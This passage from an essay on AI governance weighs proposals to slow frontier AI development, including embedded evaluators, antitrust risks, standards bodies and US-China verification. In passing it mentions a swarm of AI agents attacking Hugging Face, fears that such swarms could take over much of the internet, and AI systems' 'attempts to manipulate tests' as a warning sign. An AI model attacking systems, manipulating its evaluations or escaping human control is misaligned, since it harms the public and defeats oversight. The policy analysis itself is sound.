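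OpenAI and Anthropic defend the clauses as a reasonable response to what others do. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the general argument that restraint is rational only for a developer or country that is confident enough that its rivals are holding back too. She also grants that it is fair to ask whether leading companies' talk of safety serves their competitive interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is much more suspicious of such talk and doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He was writing about Amodei's essay, but his objection applies more strongly to a company that decides for itself when a rival's behaviour excuses it from its own rules.

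The clauses are defensible when leakage is high and someone other than the developer confirms it. As written, they let the developer decide whether leakage is high, even though it would profit from relaxing its safeguards. Embedded evaluators could check that judgement at the developers that have them.

### The argument over slowing down

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face did little damage only because the agents weren't capable enough. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

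His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace progress at the frontier. Such a law would also bind American developers that decline to join voluntarily. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

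Elon Musk endorsed the September essay but described a weaker measure. He said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside companies. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, roughly 95% of the agents were running on an internal research model.

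The main objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Wagman argues that Washington may give up a strategic advantage if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, and that Beijing has every reason to break the agreement if it restrains its own developers while suspecting American ones of carrying on in secret. Trump rejects the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," as he said at the signing of the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place.

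*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei therefore supports the three chip bills now before Congress. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise considers China too far behind to threaten the American lead. Export controls matter to the argument about pacing because it relies on this lead, and American chips have helped Chinese developers in their efforts to catch up (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026, *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*).

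The lead may be too small for this reply to work. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by only a few months on the measures described earlier. Even if the true gap is wider, it may still be too small to provide that much time.

In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, a leader that slows from 12 units of progress a year to 9 delays the frontier by three months for every year it keeps this up, so a one-year delay takes four years. If the follower depends heavily on copying the leader, it slows down too, and the delay does reach a year. But a follower that can make 11 units a year unaided takes the lead after about 19 months. By then the slowdown has delayed the frontier by just under five months, and the delay then grows by only one month a year.

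So the first two steps can cause a delay of a few months whatever China does. A delay of a year or more is possible only if the third step succeeds or if Chinese developers can't advance quickly on their own, either because they need someone to copy or because they lack chips.

Amodei also expects good practices to spread, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Such imitation can produce negative leakage. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also worries that a company that stays at the front to influence its rivals pushes them to go faster too. Apart from Amodei's own account, the best evidence for imitation is that Altman matched the evaluator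 pledge on the day Anthropic made it, although OpenAI then adopted a reduced version.

Karpf writes that Anthropic is a strange choice to set the pace for everyone because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that holds every company at its current speed preserves the current ranking. Fishing quotas based on past catches preserve the existing ranking too, which is why newcomers dislike them.

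Chinese state media made this objection on China's behalf. China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global AI governance. They have some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants both safety agreements with China and tighter limits on the chips it can buy. An outsider has less reason to join a regime if it expects its rivals to try to keep it behind either way.

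### The antitrust obstacle

American law may stop developers from agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal however good the reasons. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court found no other purpose, a safety justification would probably not save the agreement. Wording and structure matter, since a promise to slow capabilities collectively looks worse than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

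The suspicion behind the law has some basis, because companies that hold back together can profit at their customers' expense. Restraint in a fishery leaves more fish in the water, but in a software market it makes customers wait longer for better products.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their heads publicly endorsed the essay, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' statement from July as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

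Public endorsements fall short of an agreement to limit anything. The companies named no amount of compute, date or model, and their most specific promise, to let in evaluators, doesn't restrict anyone's output. The plaintiffs' case would look stronger if the companies adopted the limits in Amodei's second step.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to what they call substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability". But individual restraint is the kind most exposed to leakage. In the ten-user game, if one user halves its use, the other nine increase theirs by 90% of the amount it gave up, and its earnings fall from 100 to 52.5. If all ten halve their use, each earns 300. AI development differs from that game in important ways, but to the extent that developers compete for the same customers, one that slows down alone, as the law permits,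 would earn less and do less to slow overall development than if all of them slowed down together.

Amodei anticipated this problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he asked the government to mediate or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. That is true of evaluators, but much less clearly true of a shared limit on development speed. A law imposing the limit would avoid the problem because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

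### Bringing outsiders in

A standards body could reduce some of this leakage within the United States. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to that authority, so they can't escape its rules by resigning. An AI body would need the same legal backing. Outsiders would then have to join to sell their models in the United States, and the body would run its own tests to check compliance. If membership were voluntary, a developer with a model likely to fail could stay out.

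*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation set minimum standards and certify governments rather than companies. The organisation would check whether each government had adequate rules and enforced them, much as international bodies already audit states' oversight of aviation. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries chips and other inputs. Access to markets and hardware would give outsiders a reason to join, as trade bans do in environmental treaties.

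Certification has the advantage that inspectors deal with a few dozen governments that already have authority over their own companies. It is harder to enforce at the border, because a car part designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other, and customs officers would find it as hard to identify as goods made with CFCs. The chip restrictions are easier to enforce, but only certain countries can impose them. The standards also depend on the tests that Reuel, one of the proposal's co-authors, now describes as a mess when several agents are involved.

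China is the most important outsider, and its size would make it expensive to shut out. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

An example with invented numbers shows why the offer needs to be paired with the threat. Suppose racing is worth 50 to China, a mutual slowdown 40, and a slowdown that locks it into second place 20. Without a threat, China races. A threatened loss of trade worth 15 reduces the value of racing to 35, so China would accept the mutual slowdown but still refuse second place. To make China accept second place, the United States would have to threaten a loss worth more than 30. Carrying out that threat would also cost US importers and exporters more,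 so the threat would be less believable.

But no one can tell from trade figures whether a Chinese laboratory has slowed down. A deal reached this way would still need inspections, or monitoring of chips and large data centres, so that the United States knew when to carry out its threat and China knew when it was safe.

Wagman bases her proposal on the assumption that neither side will trust the other. She advises governments to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps of development would slow or stop when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a general speed limit. Her examples of warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

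Each government's incentive is self-preservation, since neither gains by losing control of its own systems. Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect, and wants detection to be likely enough and the penalty large enough that complying is the better choice. If cheating is worth 10 and the other side has a 25% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed 40.

Some signs are easier for a foreign government to detect than others. It might notice a huge new data centre from its power supply and chip purchases. It is much less likely to notice that AI has taken over half of a laboratory's research, which a company could report honestly, understate or not measure at all. Embedded evaluators could see this, but Beijing has no more reason to trust evaluators picked by an American company than Washington has to trust those picked by a Chinese one.

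Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, in which governments assess one another's rules against money laundering. The system works without much trust. The task force publishes lists of countries with serious failings, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier and more expensive, so being listed harms a country even if no government decides to punish it. AI has no equivalent of the international banks yet, although chip makers and cloud companies could play a similar part.

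After President Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI between the United States and China, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Neither government has publicly accepted inspections by the other or a limit on development. The channel could warn each side about an accident that has already happened, but a government considering a slowdown would also need to know whether the other had slowed down.
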